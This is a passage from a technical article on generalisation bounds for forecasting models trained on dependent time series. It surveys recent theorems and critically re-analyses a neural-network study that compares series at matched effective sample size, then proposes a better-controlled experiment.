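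The bound depends on the largest training loss, which makes it unsuitable for most noisy series. Among 18,000 Gaussian innovations, the largest is typically about four standard deviations, while the average absolute value is 0.8 standard deviations. Maurer allows the analyst to exclude a small fraction of outliers, but intends the bound for models with almost no training error. The phi-mixing condition is also strict. For a Gaussian AR(1) process, φ equals 1 at every lag because a sufficiently extreme past makes an unusual value almost certain at any later time, and the bound is then vacuous.

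The distance term G can also bring the mixing time back into the bound. *Generalization for slowly mixing processes* includes a worst-case limit on G that scales with the mixing time. But G depends on how soon the series returns near earlier values, and a series can return quickly while mixing slowly. Maurer's example is a process that steps around a cycle of N states in a fixed order, with a little randomness. Its position may depend on its starting state for an extremely long time, but it returns to each state about every N steps. The bound suits nearly periodic systems with few degrees of freedom, such as a rotating object, much better than it suits share prices.

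### Long contexts

Forecasting models usually take many past values as input. In the blocking example, a context of 32 values widened the spacing between anchors and so reduced their number. Yüksel, Even and Flammarion (2024), in *Long-Context Linear System Identification*, show that linear models do not have to pay this price. They consider N independent sequences of length T, each with d variables that depend linearly on the last p steps. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the squared error of the fitted coefficients is at most

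p d² / ( N (T − p) )

The numerator is the number of coefficients, and N(T − p) is almost the full number of time steps. Neither the context length nor the mixing time divides the sample size. For one series with 18,000 values and 32 lags, the average excess risk from an ordinary parameter count is about 32 s²/n, or 0.18% of the noise variance.

The theorem requires light-tailed noise that is independent of the past, as well as a known limit on how strongly the true model can amplify its inputs. Dependence appears only in the logarithmic factor, which grows slowly as the system becomes less stable.

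Yüksel and colleagues also study models whose context is too short, and report that in strictly stable systems the coefficients at the included lags are still learnable. In general, a fitted model cannot recover these coefficients exactly. If a series follows an AR(2) process with coefficients 0.5 and 0.3, a least-squares fit with one lag converges to 0.71, the lag-1 autocorrelation, not 0.5. However, 0.71 is the best coefficient for forecasting from one lag.

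### Many separate trajectories

Some data sets contain many independent recordings instead of one long series. Suppose there are 100 recordings of 1,000 steps each, with a mixing time of 50 steps. Treating each recording as one example gives a sample size of 100. Blocking within recordings gives about 2,000, out of 100,000 total steps.

Shekhtman, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization*, prove rates that use the total. With m trajectories of length T and p parameters, the squared parameter error is of order p/(mT), up to logarithmic factors. They use maximum likelihood, so their results are not limited to squared loss, and they do not require the series to mix. The proof has two stages:

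1. Treat each trajectory as one observation, and bound the distance between the fitted and true probability distributions of whole trajectories. The squared distance shrinks as 1/m.
2. Close to the true parameters, this squared distance is approximately a quadratic function of the parameter error, weighted by the Fisher information, which measures how much a trajectory reveals about the parameters. The information in a trajectory usually grows in proportion to T, which supplies the missing factor.

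For an AR(1) series with Gaussian noise, the Fisher information about rho in n steps is roughly n/(1 − rho²). In a long record, the variance of the least-squares estimate is close to the inverse of this, so no other standard method can estimate rho substantially more accurately.

The model must contain the true distribution, and there must be enough trajectories to reach the region where the quadratic approximation holds. Shekhtman and colleagues check the conditions for four examples, including regression with non-Gaussian noise and a simplified attention model. The trajectories must also be independent. The 321 customers in the electricity benchmark share weather and holidays, so they do not count as 321 independent trajectories.

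### Several steps ahead

At horizons beyond one step, the errors of even a perfect forecast overlap and are no longer a martingale difference sequence. A forecaster can fit the H-step rule directly, by regressing x_{t+H} on x_t, or fit the one-step rule and apply it H times. For an AR(1) series with rho = 0.8, the excess risks in units of s²/n are:

| Horizon H | n_eff of 18,000 values, direct fit | Excess risk, direct fit | Excess risk, repeated one-step rule |
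|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5,370 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| 24 | 3,950 | 12.7 | 0.02 |

Repeating the one-step rule uses the innovations efficiently, but it relies on the model being right. For the noisy thermometer, applying the coefficient 0.475 five times gives 0.024, while the best five-step coefficient is 0.39. The resulting excess risk is about 15% of the best achievable five-step risk, and a longer record does not remove it. Fitting the five-step rule directly converges to the correct coefficient, but with a smaller n_eff. Many neural forecasters predict all horizons at once, so they resemble the direct fit.

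### Other losses

Most of the single-trajectory results depend on squared loss, because its algebra separates the noise from the distance between two rules. Shekhtman and colleagues note that the existing proofs do not readily extend to absolute and quantile losses, which forecasters also use. The limitation may lie in the proofs more than in the losses. In long records with Gaussian noise, an AR(1) coefficient fitted by minimising absolute error has variance (π/2)(1 − rho²)/n. This is 57% higher than with least squares, but the full n still appears in the denominator because the sign of each innovation is as unpredictable as its value.

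### Learning a rule and measuring its error

Learning a good forecasting rule can take far fewer values than estimating its risk to the same precision. In the AR(1) example with 18,000 values, the fitted rule has an average excess risk of 0.000056 s². The best rule's losses are the squared innovations, which are independent, so n_eff for estimating its risk is the full 18,000. The standard error of that estimate is still about 0.01 s², almost 200 times the excess risk. Reducing it to 0.000056 s² would take about 650 million values.

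Dependence widens the difference. With volatility clustering, the products in least squares are still uncorrelated, but n_eff for the risk of the best rule falls below n, to n/3 in the earlier ARCH(1) example. Overlapping multi-step errors also reduce n_eff for the risk, even if the forecaster already knows the best rule.

The excess-risk guarantees also describe average conditions. *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data* (2025) measures risk on a new observation that is independent of the training record, but notes that risk conditional on the observed past has a more attractive interpretation for time series. In the AR(1) example, the excess risk of the next forecast is the squared coefficient error times the square of the current value, so it is nine times its average when the series is three standard deviations from its mean.

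## A neural network compared at matched effective sample size

In a paper first posted in August 2025, Gahtan and Bronstein argue that researchers comparing series with different dependence should give each series the same n_eff, not the same length. When they trained neural networks on series matched this way, the generalisation gaps were much smaller for strongly dependent series than for weakly dependent ones. But the strongly dependent series were also six times as long, and length alone may explain the difference.

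### The protocol and its results

Suppose a researcher trains the same network on two AR(1) series of 16,384 values, one with rho = 0.2 and one with rho = 0.8. Their effective sample sizes for the mean are 10,922 and 1,820. Gahtan and Bronstein object that such a comparison changes the amount of information as well as the dependence, so a difference in results could come from either. They therefore fix n_eff and calculate the length N from the AR(1) formula:

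N = n_eff × (1 + rho)/(1 − rho)

| rho | Length for n_eff = 500 | Length for n_eff = 2,000 | Length for n_eff = 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 749 | 2,999 | 23,999 |
| 0.4 | 1,166 | 4,666 | 37,333 |
| 0.6 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 64,000 |
| 0.8 | 4,500 | 18,000 | 144,000 |

The experiment used temporal convolutional networks, in which each layer slides short filters along the series and each output depends only on inputs at that time and earlier. The networks read 32 values and forecast the next. They had 2, 4, 6 or 8 layers and were trained at four values of rho and six values of n_eff from 500 to 16,000. With three random seeds for each combination, there were 288 runs.

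At n_eff = 2,000, the average gap was 0.074 ± 0.081 for rho = 0.2 and 0.018 ± 0.036 for rho = 0.8, which is 76% smaller. As n_eff grew, the gap shrank roughly as n_eff^−1.21 for rho = 0.2 and n_eff^−0.89 for rho = 0.8, whereas the bound shrinks only as n_eff^−0.5. The abstract gives exponents of −0.9 to −1.2, which leaves out the exponent of −0.65 for rho = 0.6.

In an earlier version of the paper, Gahtan and Bronstein wrote that the networks' causal design exploits regularities in dependent data. In the current abstract, they claim only that stronger dependence can reduce the generalisation gap at equal n_eff.

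### Heart recordings

They also trained networks on electrocardiograms from two public databases, but did not match n_eff because they could not control the dependence in a heartbeat. Instead they varied the raw length N and the depth, meaning the number of layers. The generalisation gap shrank as N to the power −0.79 and grew roughly in proportion to depth, while their theory predicts growth with the square root of depth. The exponent of N was −0.54 for two layers, −1.08 for four and −0.63 for eight. At the longest length, 16,384 readings, the gap rose again at every depth.

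A researcher could match effective sample sizes without controlling the dependence, by estimating tau from each recording and cutting the recordings to lengths with equal n_eff. This is difficult because these recordings are short. At 250 readings per second, a typical rate according to the earlier version, 16,384 consecutive readings last 66 seconds and contain about 80 heartbeats.

The earlier version also assumed that dependence in such signals fades very quickly, at a rate of 0.2 to 0.4 per reading, based on studies in which correlations halve in less than 10 seconds. At 250 readings per second, even correlations that halve in one second give a rate of only 0.0028. The usual delay is then about 3,500 readings, so a record of 16,384 readings yields four anchors. The version's own example, with a rate of 0.5, yields 780 anchors.

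### Depth, kernel size and weight norms in the bound

The anchor bound has a complexity term that allows for choosing a network from a class. For a convolutional network it grows in proportion to

R × X × √( D ln p / B )

- D is the depth, and p is the kernel size, the number of time steps that each filter spans (3 in the current description of the experiments).
- B is the number of anchors.
- X is the largest possible size of an input window, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared values.
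- R is the product of the norm limits of all layers. To get a layer's norm, one takes the square root of the sum of squared weights for each filter and adds these up over the filters. The norm limits how much the layer can amplify its input.

A convolutional network uses the same filters at every time step, so a longer context does not add weights, but it does increase X, the maximum Euclidean norm of an input window. If values lie between −3 and 3, a window of 32 values has a norm of up to 3√32 ≈ 17.

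Depth increases this term through √D and usually through R as well. If every layer has a norm limit of 2, going from two layers to eight doubles √D and raises R from 4 to 256, so the whole term grows 128-fold.

With four layers, kernels of size 3 and 230 anchors, the square root is 0.14. Multiplying by 17 gives 2.3 even if R is 1. Under squared loss, with forecasts and targets both limited to ±3, rescaling the loss to lie between 0 and 1 divides this by 3. The bound then doubles the result, giving 1.6. Since the rescaled loss cannot exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing, even before any further constant is included. Trained networks also have much larger norms. For eight-layer networks on heart recordings, Gahtan and Bronstein report total norms of about 300 for the shortest records and just under 50 for records of 8,192 readings.

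In the matched experiments the gap was always less than 2% of the bound, so a gap of 0.074 implies a bound of more than 3.7. By comparison, always forecasting the mean of that series has a squared error of only 1.04 if the innovations have variance 1. The bound is loose because it must hold for the worst network within the norm limits and the worst series with the same mixing rate, and because it counts only one window in 78.

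The different rates of decline are less surprising than Gahtan and Bronstein suggest. Their bound limits chance deviations between risk and training loss, which shrink as one over the square root of the sample size. Under squared loss, a fitted model close to the best rule also has a systematic gap between the two. With k free coefficients and innovation variance s², least squares makes the training loss about k s²/N lower than the best possible risk and the model's risk about k s²/N higher, so the average gap is about 2k s²/N. This average gap shrinks with exponent −1 in N, whether or not the model exploits any dependence.

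The earlier version stated a different theorem:

gap ≤ C₁ R √( D p ln N / N ) + C₀ + √( ln(1/delta) / N )

Here C₀ is the constant in the mixing assumption beta(k) ≤ C₀ e^(−ck), where c is the decay rate. It does not shrink as the record grows. For an AR(1) process with rho = 0.8 it is about 0.32, 18 times the measured gap. The current version moves it into the probability that the bound fails, replaces N with the number of anchors, and reduces the dependence on kernel size from √p to √(ln p).

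The earlier version has two other problems. Gahtan and Bronstein fitted the formula to their 288 runs and obtained a constant term of C₀ = 2.57. A least-squares fit with a constant term reproduces the average of the data, and the other fitted term is positive, so the average gap would have to exceed 2.57. However, the gaps they print for n_eff = 2,000 are below 0.1. They also say that doubling the depth requires four times as much data. Depth and length enter their formula as D/N, so, apart from the logarithm, twice as much data is enough if R stays the same.

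### Other bounds for networks on dependent data

Several recent error bounds for neural networks keep the full n, up to logarithmic factors. Brown's *Statistical Properties of Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Data* (2025) studies fully connected networks with no limits on their weights. If the series is stationary, its beta-mixing coefficients fall geometrically and the inputs are bounded, the error shrinks at the same rate as for independent data, up to a power of ln n. *A general framework for deep learning* (2025) obtains the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, for several types of mixing. For a target function of smoothness s with d inputs, that rate is n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

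The main rate is slow for long contexts. With 32 inputs and s = 2, it is n^(−0.11), so increasing n from 3,000 to 18,000 reduces the error by only 18%. The logarithmic factor can also be large. For one type of mixing it is (ln n)³, which is about 940 at n = 18,000.

Such theorems often assume that training finds the best network in a class. *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026) analyses over-parameterised networks trained by gradient descent on beta-mixing data. Its worked example assumes that the noise is independent of all the inputs, so it does not cover forecasting a series from its own past.

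Other proofs still count blocks, but some use the blocks more economically. *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (2026) cuts a record of T steps into T/(2a) pairs of blocks of length a. For a function g with values between 0 and 1, the resulting bound is

average expected value of g ≤ 2 × (observed average of g) + (16/3) a ln(2/delta) / T

The block length affects only a term that shrinks as 1/T, which is 0.085 with T = 18,000, a = 78 and delta = 0.05. The factor of 2 would loosen the bound substantially for an ordinary loss, but it matters little if g measures the distance from the best rule, because that distance is close to zero for a good model. As in the other blocking proofs, the coupling error adds to the probability of failure.

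Recurrent networks raise a further difficulty because their hidden state summarises the whole past, so there is no finite window to separate. *Generative sequence modeling for infinite memory processes via predictive states* (2026) sets the hidden state to zero before the most recent updates, so that the shortened forecast depends on a finite stretch of the series. The proof then subtracts the length of that stretch from the mixing lag. Gahtan and Bronstein make the same adjustment for their context of 32 values.

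*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) explains why standard proofs fail for a network trained on one Markov chain. Those proofs replace a single training example with a fresh one and leave the others unchanged, but in a chain the later values depend on the replaced example. The analysis therefore uses inequalities for dependent data, in which slow mixing reduces the information from each observation.

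A transformer, a network that weighs all earlier positions in its input, can instead learn from many separate sequences. *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* (2026) bounds the error with a term of order p ln(pN)/N, where N is now the number of independent sequences and p is the size of the network. The term does not include the sequence length, so extra time steps do not improve the guarantee. The theorem requires at least two sequences, so it does not cover a single series of 18,000 values.

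Most of these bounds require the analyst to know how quickly dependence fades. *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (2025) estimates it instead. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a model drawn at random from a distribution, and they add a penalty for how far training has moved that distribution from one fixed in advance. Here the dependence enters through the pseudo-spectral gap, which describes how quickly the influence of a chain's starting state fades. If the chain has finitely many states, the gap can be bounded from the data. There is also a version of the bound for autoregressive processes.

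Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *The Language of Time*, consider large forecasting models that split many different series into patches and treat the patches like words. They prove that patching preserves the decay of dependence, so bounds for mixing sequences apply to the patches. The number of patches is still a nominal sample size, not an effective one.

### Does dependence help, or does length?

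Several quantities could govern the gap in Gahtan and Bronstein's experiment, and matching one of them leaves the others unequal. The current version of the paper presents n_eff as aligned with the number of anchors, but the matched series have different numbers of anchors. For rho = 0.2, dependence fades within a few steps and the delay is about 37, nearly all of it from the 32-value context, so a series of 2,999 values yields only 78 anchors.

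| Quantity assumed to govern the gap | rho = 0.2 | rho = 0.8 | Predicted ratio of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| n_eff for the mean | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 |
| Anchors, with the gap shrinking as 1/√B | 78 | 230 | 1.7 |
| Raw length, with the gap shrinking as 1/N | 2,999 | 18,000 | 6 |

The observed ratio of the two gaps is 4.1. In theory, raw length is the better measure of sample size for one-step forecasts of an AR(1) series under squared loss, as the error of the fitted AR(1) coefficient showed. By the formula 2k s²/N, with s² = 1, the gaps correspond to about 110 free coefficients for rho = 0.2 and 160 for rho = 0.8, a modest difference given the noise in both figures.

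The ratio may be below 6 partly because of chance errors in the measured losses. If the experiment recorded absolute gaps, as the formulas in the paper suggest, these errors would raise the averages. Chance errors shrink as 1/√N, so they fall by a factor of 2.4 between 3,000 and 18,000 values. Combined with a gap that shrinks as 1/N, they would give a ratio between 2.4 and 6 and an exponent between −0.5 and −1. The exponent of −1.21 for rho = 0.2 is outside that range, but it comes from a fit to only six noisy averages.

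The predicted ratio of 6 assumes the same innovation variance at every rho. If Gahtan and Bronstein had rescaled all series to variance 1, the innovation variance would be 0.96 for rho = 0.2 and 0.36 for rho = 0.8, and the ratio predicted from raw length would be 16. The estimated ratio is imprecise, with a rough 95% interval of 1.1 to 15 based on the spread between runs.

An AR(1) series is also a poor test of whether networks exploit temporal structure, because the best forecast is rho times the latest value, which a network can compute without depth or memory beyond one step.

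### The fixed-length runs

A comparison at equal raw length would distinguish between the explanations. Gahtan and Bronstein describe 960 such runs, with the same four values of rho and four depths, six lengths from 512 to 16,384, and ten seeds. The appendix shows only the networks' weight norms, which increase with depth and are noticeably larger at the longest length, and not how the gaps depend on rho.

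The earlier version describes the gaps in words, but its descriptions conflict. One passage says that, for series of 16,384 values, the gaps are between 0.01 and 0.08 and similar for all rho. Another says that weakly dependent series have a slight advantage at that length, and a third says that they do worse at every length. The current abstract says that the benefit of dependence reverses at fixed length, which agrees only with the second description.

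In the matched runs, the gap for rho = 0.2 is 0.074 at 2,999 values. Extrapolating to 18,000 values with the fitted exponent of −1.21 gives a gap of 0.0085. The measured gap for rho = 0.8 at that length is 0.018, about twice as large. This rough comparison suggests that strong dependence does not help at equal length, but it relies on the same noisy averages and cannot show that strong dependence hurts.

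### The statistics

Gahtan and Bronstein report that the difference at n_eff = 2,000 has p < 0.001 and an effect size (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation) of about 1.5. The averages they print support neither figure. If the numbers after ± are standard deviations, Welch's t-test with 12 runs per condition gives t = 2.2 and p = 0.045, and the effect size is 0.9. If they are standard errors, the evidence is much weaker. Even an effect size of 1.5 would give a p-value slightly above 0.001 with 12 runs per condition.

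They also say they corrected for multiple comparisons. Four values of rho give six pairwise comparisons, so a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, would raise 0.045 to 0.27.

The 12 runs in each condition combine four depths with three seeds, so they are not 12 repetitions of one experiment. According to the earlier version, the advantage of rho = 0.8 was minimal with two layers and absent with eight, so most of it comes from the six runs with four or six layers. If the seed also determined the simulated series, each condition had three independent series, shared by all four depths.

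Gahtan and Bronstein also used the test loss for early stopping, which favours networks that happen to do well on the test data. The test loss therefore underestimates the risk, and the gap is too small. The size of this error probably varies with the length of the series, which differs sixfold between the conditions.

### The case for matching, and a decisive experiment

Comparing models on series of equal length can also mislead. Persistence reduces the available information when the model class does not contain the true rule, or when the model forecasts many steps ahead directly. A researcher could then mistake the effect of having less information for an effect of the architecture.

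The n_eff to match depends on the task. For training a correctly specified one-step rule under squared loss, matching n_eff means using series of equal length. For a misspecified rule, an analyst could use the residuals of a preliminary fit to estimate tau for the products of input and forecast error. Gahtan and Bronstein also recommend reporting both the raw length and n_eff. This takes almost no effort and is useful as long as researchers state which quantity their n_eff refers to.

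A decisive experiment would train networks at every combination of rho and raw length, and fit

gap ∝ N^(−a) × tau^b

to the results. If raw length governs the gap, b is zero. If n_eff for the mean governs it, b equals a, and at equal length the gap for rho = 0.8 is about six times that for rho = 0.2 when a is 1. The 960 fixed-length runs may already be enough for this. They include 40 runs for each rho and length, and if their relative spread is similar to that of the matched runs, a sixfold difference would be about five standard errors from zero on a logarithmic scale.

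New runs would need the same innovation variance at every rho, a fresh series for each run, and the same number of training updates at every series length. Early stopping should use a separate validation series. A test series of a million values would estimate each network's risk with a standard error of about 0.0014. The best possible risk is known for an AR(1) process, so the experiment could also report excess risk. This would show whether a network forecasts well, which a small gap does not, because a network that learned nothing would also have a small gap.

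The comparison should include a task for which theory predicts that persistence increases excess risk. The noisy thermometer would be suitable, because a rule that uses only its latest reading has about four times the excess risk it would have with independent data. A network restricted to one reading should show the same increase, and one that reads 32 values should avoid most of it.
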